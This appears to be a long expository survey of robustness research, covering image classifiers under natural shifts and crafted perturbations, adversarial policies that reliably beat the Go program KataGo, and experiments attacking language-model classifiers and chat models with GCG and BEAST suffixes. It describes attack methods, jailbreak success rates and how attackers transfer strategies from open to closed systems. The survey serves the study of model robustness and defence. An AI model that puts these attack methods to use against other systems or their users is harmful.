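An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most research on its robustness uses two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers have become much better at recognising photographs unlike the ones they were trained on, but have improved far less at resisting small crafted changes to a picture, which researchers first described in 2013.

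### Old models, new photographs

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models to do well on the same test pictures, so high scores might have come from familiarity with the test. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and hired online workers to check the labels under nearly the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the original source, and two of the researchers did the job of the students who had labelled the first set. The team then ran dozens of models from a decade of research on the new pictures.

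Every model did worse, losing 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 83% to 72%. On a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses, that model's loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

If tuning to the old test were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. In fact they tended to lose the least. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs closely followed a straight line:

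$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the gain was larger, at 1.69 points on the new test for each point on the old one.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Their workers had picked out, from a grid of candidates, the photographs that showed a given object, and the models' accuracy depended heavily on the share of workers who had picked each photograph. On the main new test, where that share averaged 73%, close to the 71% for the originals, models lost 11.8 points. They lost only 3.2 points on another set, with an average of 85%, and gained 2.1 on a third, with 93%. The labels were correct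 in all three sets. The size of the drop therefore depends on how the photographs are chosen as well as on the models. The drop is still a sign of weakness in the models, because people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 pictures as on the old ones.

### Effective robustness

The newer models in this experiment did better on the new photographs mostly because they did better on photographs in general. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined *effective robustness* as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that its ordinary score predicts:

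$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

The function *β* is the trend line through standard models, which had no special training for robustness. For example, the line from the 2019 experiment predicts that a classifier scoring 75% on the old ImageNet test will score 63% on the new one. If the classifier scores 66% instead, its effective robustness is 3 points. For a second classifier that scores 80% on the old test, the line predicts 68.6%, so a score of 69% on the new test gives it an effective robustness of only 0.4 points. The second classifier is the better choice for someone who just wants photographs labelled, but nearly all of its advantage comes from being more accurate in general.

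The ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents does not separate effective robustness from the effect of higher ordinary accuracy. Models exactly on the line have a ratio of 0.84 at 75% ordinary accuracy and 0.86 at 80%, so the ratio improves even when effective robustness stays at zero.

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They distinguished natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs from a different source, from synthetic shifts, in which a researcher adds blur, noise or a crafted perturbation. Most techniques for making models robust gave little or no robustness to natural shifts. Training on far more data helped somewhat. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs from 8.6 points to 7.5. But another model, trained on about 300 times the usual amount of data, had an effective robustness (accuracy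 under a shift beyond what its standard accuracy predicts) of −0.23 points.

Resistance to crafted perturbations was also practically unrelated to effective robustness on the new ImageNet photographs, with a correlation of −0.05. Adversarial training did help models give consistent answers on neighbouring frames of a video, raising effective robustness by 6.7 points on one test. But the trained models were still on average 8.5 points less accurate there than comparable models without the training, because their accuracy was lower to begin with.

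In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the straight-line pattern holds. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models, from neural networks to much older statistical methods, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After rescaling the axes, they used *R²*, which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how well a line fitted the points.

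| Shift | Models | *R²* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a remade CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to the remade ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to cameras in new places (models first trained on ImageNet) | 66 | 0.881 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of its training pictures moved it along the line but not off it.

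The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of breast tissue and tested them on tissue from a hospital not represented in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new one, so a hospital that wants to buy such a system should test it on its own slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data negative.

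### What CLIP changed

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the name of each class and picks the best match, so it can be tested on ImageNet without having been trained on it.

CLIP was well above the line, a result that several years of work on special techniques had not achieved. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Radford and colleagues, reports that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, reports that CLIP lost 6 points on the remade ImageNet test, while most earlier models lost 12.

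CLIP lost nearly all of its effective robustness when Radford and colleagues fitted it to ImageNet's own training photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, equal to about three years of progress at the time, but its average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text in testing, and the training objective. To isolate the role of text in training, they recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one model on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with class labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust than the other. Of the five factors, only the variety of the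 training images made much difference.

This left open whether CLIP could recognise new kinds of picture or had already seen every kind in the tests during training. The first attempt to find out, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP stayed about as robust as before. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other artworks had remained in the training set.

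Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed all artwork from the training data. They built a filter to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other artwork, and trained a CLIP model on 57 million photographs alone. It correctly classified 17.8% of the artwork in their tests, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on 57 million randomly chosen images. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with artwork raised this to 40.8%. On tests made up of photographs, the photograph-only model did as well as the model trained on randomly chosen images, or slightly better. CLIP could recognise sketches largely because its training data from the web contained many of them.

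Radford and colleagues had suspected something like this from the start. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, an old set of handwritten digits, and a very simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels did better. They searched the training data and found almost nothing that looked like those digits. In their view, CLIP avoids brittle generalisation without solving it, and depends on the dataset being large enough that nothing is unfamiliar.

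Two other papers limit the claim. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) argues that ImageNet is an unfair baseline for a model that never trained on it, and finds that CLIP's advantage shrinks when accuracy on shifted images is predicted from accuracy on several ordinary test sets. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP is generally no more robust than standard models when the shifts are not natural.

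For many users, such as the shop in the earlier example that wants to sort customers' photographs of broken furniture, it hardly matters whether the classifier generalises to table legs or has already seen thousands of them. It does matter for kinds of pictures that are scarce on the web. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP could be close to guessing when asked how far away the nearest car in a photograph was.

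It also makes robustness harder to measure. The older tests use blur, noise and compression, which are all common in web images, so modern models have already been trained on them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that are very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. Many models did badly, but the best equalled or beat the best human participants, whereas people had outperformed models in earlier experiments of this kind.

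For unfamiliar photographs, the evidence mostly supports the view that robustness and capability rise together. Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary test data are also more accurate on shifted data, and one score usually predicts the other. On the remade ImageNet test, accuracy rises by slightly more percentage points than on the original, but errors fall by a smaller proportion. When accuracy on the original test rises from 70% to 80%, errors fall by a third there and by about a quarter on the remade test, which gives some support to the claim that robustness lags. The larger jump in robustness that came with CLIP depended on more varied training data, and it is smaller or absent for kinds of images missing from that data.

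### Changes too small to notice

A digital picture stores each pixel as a few colour values between 0 and 255. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, an attacker may change every value by up to 8, which people can barely see in most pictures. Researchers call this a *bounded perturbation*. Under this bound, the set *A(x)* in the earlier formula for worst-case error contains every picture whose values are all within 8 of the original's. A real attacker could also put a sticker on an object or photograph it from an odd angle, which the test does not cover.

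The usual way to search this set is *projected gradient descent*. The attacker needs access to the model's internal numbers. From these, a computer works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the model's error, moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{error}(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

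Here *α* is the step size and "clip" does the pulling back. Because the steps all push towards the same mistake, hundreds of changes that would each be harmless alone can together cause a wrong answer.

Adversarial training runs this search on every training picture and trains the classifier on the results. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten search steps make each round of training take nine times as much computation.

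### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Adversarial training tends to make a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues argued that better training methods may be unable to prevent this loss, because the task itself can cause it.

In a simplified version of their argument, a classifier uses two kinds of clue to tell cats from dogs. Head shape gives the right answer in 95% of pictures, and a small perturbation can't change it. Fur texture supplies hundreds of faint clues that are nearly uninformative individually but almost always right when combined. A small perturbation can reverse all of these faint clues at once.

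A classifier that uses only the head is right 95% of the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. To reach 99%, it can be wrong in only 1% of pictures, so in the 5% where the head is misleading, it must go by the fur at least four times out of five. But an attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of pictures by reversing the fur. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from natural ones, so it gets at least four out of five of them wrong. Its accuracy under attack is then at most 19%, at least 76 points lower than when it used only the head.

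The logic is sound, but it applies to an invented task, and real pictures may differ. People recognise animals accurately and barely notice the perturbations, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. Others have tried to reduce the trade-off in practice with better training, or by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

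Adversarially trained models have become more accurate on unaltered images, but they still trail ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models' average accuracy on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary model's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period, so the gap shrank from 25 points to about 14. Part of the gap exists because robust models often use older designs. But when compared with ordinary models of exactly the same design, robust models were still 4 to 14 points less accurate on average, depending on the test. No robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points, and some of those counterparts were only approximate matches.

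These figures show that anyone who uses a robust classifier today gives up some accuracy on unaltered images, but they don't establish Tsipras and colleagues' claim that the loss is unavoidable.

### The record on CIFAR-10

Published defences are often weaker than first reported, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened in 2020, tests them in one standard way. It runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of projected gradient descent, and counts the test pictures that the model still classifies correctly. AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each model, but it isn't tailored to each defence. A better-designed attack might therefore fool a model more often, and RobustBench accepts lower accuracy figures from researchers who achieve this.

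The table shows leading robust models on CIFAR-10 beside the best ordinary accuracy of any model at the time.

| Date of model | Accuracy under attack | Same model's ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | 99.4% |
| October 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| April 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| June 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |

When Bunzel examined the leaderboard in July 2026, the June 2024 model was still at the top, and no entry was newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

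Among robust models, accuracy under attack and ordinary accuracy rose together. From the first row to the last, errors under attack fell from 40.5% to 24.7% and ordinary errors fell from 10.3% to 6.4%, a reduction of nearly two-fifths in each case. But the most robust model still gets about one in four pictures wrong under attack, far more than the one in 200 that the best ordinary classifier gets wrong on unaltered pictures.

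The task is also easy, with ten classes and tiny pictures. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading robust model reaches 44.8% accuracy under attack, and the best ordinary model reaches 96.1% without an attack.

### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether robust classifiers were simply too small and had seen too little data. They trained models with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable numbers on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, which other AI models had generated. They then fitted equations that predict a model's error from its size *N*, the number of training pictures *D* and the quality of those pictures. For pictures of perfect quality, the main equation reduces to

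$$\text{error} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

A bigger model reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but neither reduces the remaining error, *E*.

According to the equations, earlier researchers had trained overly large models on too few pictures. By correcting this, Bartoldson and colleagues produced the model in the table's April 2024 row, which beat the previous record by nearly 3 points.

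The longer-term forecast was that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off at about 90%, which is roughly how well people do. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record model had used a little more than 10²¹. The forecast extends a curve far beyond the data and assumes the training methods of 2024, so it is stronger evidence that scale alone won't solve the problem than that the problem can't be solved.

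They also wanted to know why the curve stopped at 90%. Their best model had failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures, and three members of the team tried to label those failures. Assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, labelling the same pictures, would have reached 85.3%.

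The explanation was that some of the pictures no longer matched their labels. To fool a fairly robust model, an attack has to make meaningful changes to the picture, and in pictures this small it could turn a blurred horse into something most people would call another animal. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid. Without those pictures, their model's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate rose to 96.5%. That estimate rests on a very small sample of three researchers, and the attack targeted the model's weaknesses, not theirs. Still, the result suggests that much of the shortfall from 100% comes from the test itself. On the valid pictures, the model trails people by about 17 points.

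The June 2024 model is the only improvement on the leaderboard since then. Its 1.6-point gain came from adjusting a network of the same design after training.

For crafted changes, the history best fits the claim that robustness lags behind capability. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly perfect by 2019, while accuracy under attack was much lower and has been rising towards it since. That rise depended on training aimed at the attacks. Developers who pursued ordinary accuracy alone would have gained little robustness, which is closer to what the independence claim predicts. Ren and colleagues likewise found that robustness benchmarks differ in how closely they follow capability. Consistent with the trade-off claim, making a particular classifier more robust lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat, though less than it used to. But nothing in this record suggests that successive generations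 of robust classifiers have become easier to attack.

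## Go programs: superhuman play with exploitable blind spots

Go is a cleaner test than image classification, because the best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. An image classifier that makes mistakes under attack that a person wouldn't may simply not be good enough yet. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it.

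### How KataGo works and how strong it is

KataGo is a free program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo could just play the most probable move, but it normally searches first, trying out sequences of moves and using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Each step of this search is a *visit*. When it is KataGo's turn in one of these imagined games, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

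$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, \pi(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{N - 1}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions already examined after that move, $\pi(c)$ is the probability the network gives it, *N* counts all the positions examined from this point on, and *N(c)* counts those that follow *c*. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, the second favours moves with a high $\pi(c)$ that the search has barely examined, and *α* sets the balance between them. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games, which improves the next search.

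*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human beyond about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits its estimated rating was more than 600 points above the best human's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. The estimate is rough because it chains together results from several programs.

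In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. After a heavy defeat in the first game, he won the second by choosing an opening that settled much of the board early and then protecting his lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). This was ordinary good play with a head start and did not depend on any blind spot.

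### Training an opponent to find the flaw

Wang and colleagues looked for blind spots by training a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started out playing at random, and its network was much smaller than KataGo's. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

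The first successful adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

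They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, which also worked without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary itself used 600.

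This *cyclic attack* gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information travels round the ring inside the network, so that the network counts the same empty points several times and rates the group as very safe.

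More search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

Ordinary progress had already fixed some cruder weaknesses. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. The best of the crude programs tried on the later network played around the edge of the board. It won 45% of its games as white when KataGo didn't search, but did badly once KataGo used even four visits. So robustness rose with capability against opponents that weren't trying to find a weakness.

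### Why beginners beat the adversary

The adversary is a poor Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A member of the team who was new to the game beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It ranked as a novice on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games.

This happens because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap. The strategy works only if the opponent fails to save the ring, and a person who has played for a few months can usually see how to save it. Wang and colleagues also noticed that a very weak early version of KataGo often escaped a related attack. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. A stronger player doesn't make these unnecessary moves, so it loses that accidental protection.

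Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that even the best humans almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Shin, by contrast, needed a two-stone advantage for himself, though he faced a newer KataGo.

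### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions taken from cyclic attacks. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. But the extra training positions had increased the compute an attack needed. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that a win rate above 90% would have taken about 10,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with 2,223 for the original attack.

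*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One consisted of nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional network's local view might cause the problem.

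Each defence failed against a newly trained attack. The last column shows the computing power used to train the attack as a percentage of that used to train its victim. For the undefended 2022 network, Tseng and colleagues put this figure at 10%. Wang and colleagues had put it at 14%, using a deliberately low estimate of the computing power used to train KataGo.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's compute relative to victim's |
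|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Extra positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Extra positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Extra positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
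| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

These shares include the computing power used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. Someone who already had the May 2023 attack could adapt it to beat the May 2024 network with about 290 processor-days, less than 1% of what that network's training took. The transformer's share is 467% mostly because Tseng and colleagues trained it so briefly, so the figure is weak evidence that the defence worked. Adapting the original adversary took about three-quarters as much computing power as training the transformer.

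Over the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The separately trained attack won only 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack took little computing power, and searching for new attacks took 18 times as much. But the new attacks were mostly variations on the ring, with differences a human would hardly notice, and training on one variation did little to help KataGo against the next.

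The defense also made the network weaker at normal play, a loss Gleave calls a robustness tax. The defended network lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from, a gap of roughly 115 rating points, though it is still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental conflict between playing well and resisting attack, since a player who can't be exploited is a better player. If so, this tax came from the training method, unlike the one Tsipras and colleagues derived for their invented classification task.

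Tseng and colleagues also propose calling a system *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not, at any point, take over some of its decisions and consistently get a substantially better result without hindsight. This standard doesn't depend on how hard anyone has attacked the system. None of the defended programs met it, because an amateur could stop these attacks virtually every time.

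A commenter on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or endless errors for new adversaries to find. Later results don't fit either description neatly. Most of the successful attacks used the ring, which suggests one persistent flaw, but the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, did not involve a ring.

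### Networks since 2024

KataGo's website announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, then transformer models that it calls stronger and more efficient than all their predecessors. KataGo began using the transformer models for its training games in August. Its published ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness they all share.

Switching to transformers could help but probably won't eliminate the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable, though they don't rule out that a much deeper one would resist attack. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which a network combining transformer and convolutional designs handled cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional one but still made mistakes. They suspect the cause is self-play, which the new transformers still learn from. A program that plays only copies of itself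 is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would choose, and both copies misjudge those positions in the same way.

### From Go to other systems

KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose reliably to a weak opponent who has found the right strategy. Tseng and colleagues go further and argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings, because an attacker can only make legal moves, training is already adversarial, and the programs already play far better than people. If defences fail even in Go, they expect robustness to be harder in open-ended settings.

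This is a good argument about the defender's task, but Go also made the attacker's task unusually easy because KataGo did not change while the adversary trained. Downloadable language models are just as fixed, but a company can change a model it runs on its own computers, and the attacker may then have to start again. For example, the adversary retrained in 2023 won only 56% of games against the older KataGo that its predecessor had beaten 97% of the time. Changing the model doesn't always help the defender, however. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attack success fell from 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the next release, Fable 5.1.

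The adversary also had no set limit on attempts, and played about a million games. An attacker can do the same with a downloaded language model, but a company that hosts its model can charge for each attempt, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, in which the defender updates itself while the attacker is still learning. An attacker can get around such limits by practising on an open system and using the result on a closed one. In Go, this worked poorly when the adversary did it automatically, but very well once a person understood the idea.

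Finally, a Go program can count the score, so every game gave the adversary a clear signal to learn from. The fraudster with the doctored receipt gets a nearly equally clear signal, because the refund either arrives or doesn't. But someone who jailbreaks a model to get dangerous technical instructions may be unable to tell whether they are correct. Go is therefore a closer analogy for prompt injection than for many kinds of misuse.

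Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) provides some evidence from other games, though it tested a different attack, in which an adversary could take away some of a player's options. No opponent can do this in an ordinary game of Go. The attack badly weakened self-play programs in seven small games, mostly forms of poker, and further training did not help them recover.

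If self-play is the cause, the flaw may not carry over to language models in the same form, since they learn first from text written by many people. Explaining an attack in words is also a possible defence for language models, but not for KataGo. A Go teacher can explain the cyclic attack to a novice in a few words, and the novice will then know how to stop it. KataGo can learn this only from examples, and after more than a year of them it still hadn't learned the general rule. A developer can put a warning in a language model's instructions, but it protects the model only if the model recognises the next variation of an attack and the attacker can't persuade it to ignore the warning.

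## Language models of increasing size and compute: controlled experiments

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues separated the effect of model size from the effect of developers' safety work. They attacked families of open models whose members differ mainly in size, first without safety training and then with measured amounts of it.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of models. Pythia allows the cleaner comparison because all ten of its models learned from the same collection of text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models have between 14 million and 12 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. The other family was Qwen2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It is closer to commercial models, but its developers haven't published its training data.

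They turned the models into classifiers that choose between two answers. The six tasks were to spot spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the less harmful of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. An attack succeeded if the model answered correctly before it and wrongly after it, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't count. On spam, the smallest Pythia model scored 98% and the largest 99%, so differences in robustness on that task have little to do with skill at it. A seventh task tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had received safety training, would keep refusing harmful requests under attack.

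All three attacks add a short string of text to the input. The simplest tries strings at random. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for a string that causes an error, much as projected gradient descent uses them to change pixels. BEAST is weaker than GCG but doesn't need gradients.

Howe and colleagues measured the attacker's and defender's compute in arithmetic operations. Running a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 2*ND* operations, and training it on them takes about 6*ND*. The defender uses compute to find attacks on training examples and then to train on them, while the attacker uses it only for the search. A larger model takes more compute to run and therefore to attack, so they often report the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute used in the model's original training. For Pythia, a hundred attack steps take the same fraction at every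 model size.

### Size without safety training

Larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no clear difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Size alone was not enough to tell how robust a model would be on a given task, which is roughly what the independence claim predicts.

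Among the chat models, by contrast, each larger model resisted attack better than the one below it. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example in safety training. That is plausible, but they did not test chat models without safety training, so the larger models may instead have been better at recognising harmful requests.

Results for the attacker were much more regular. If *ρ* is the attack success rate and *κ* the attacker's compute, the data roughly follow

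$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model, the task and the attack. Suppose *a* is 0.5. An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time will then succeed about 9% of the time with a hundred times the compute, and about 50% with a hundred times more again. Larger models usually had a lower *a*, so extra compute bought less against them, but there were exceptions, including BEAST on spam.

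### Training on attacks

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so these classifiers avoided the loss in ordinary performance seen when image classifiers and KataGo were made more robust. Perhaps the tasks were too easy for such a loss to appear.

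Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more *sample-efficient*. But the largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and each round takes correspondingly more compute. Overall, the larger models were less *compute-efficient*. They also kept whatever lead they had at the start but did not extend it.

When Howe and colleagues trained models on GCG and then attacked them with BEAST, the protection carried over at every size. Training on random strings helped small models somewhat against GCG, cutting its success from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large ones less. In training, the attack text had always come at the end of the input. When it appeared slightly earlier, the large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones gained little from the training. When it appeared at the very beginning,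 no model was reliably protected. Training protected larger models against a wider range of attacks, but a large enough change to the attack still defeated them, much as new variations on the ring defeated KataGo.

### What doubling compute buys each side

Howe and colleagues also asked how much an attacker must spend to succeed on 2% of inputs as the defender spends more on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the answer is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which means that

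$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

Here *D* is the defender's compute, *A* is the compute the attacker needs for each input, and *s* is the slope of the line. If *s* were 1, doubling *D* would double *A*, and neither side would gain an advantage if both doubled their compute. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied.

A slope of 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic, makes the lag claim precise. When the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only 41% more to keep its success rate at 2%. If the attacker doubles its compute too, its success rate rises above 2%. After ten doublings on each side, both have 1,024 times their original compute, but the attacker needs only 32 times its original compute to maintain the 2% rate.

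The slope describes how the balance between attacker and defender changes, not which side spends more compute today. The defender runs adversarial training once to protect every input, whereas an attacker with a 2% success rate spends compute on about fifty inputs for each success.

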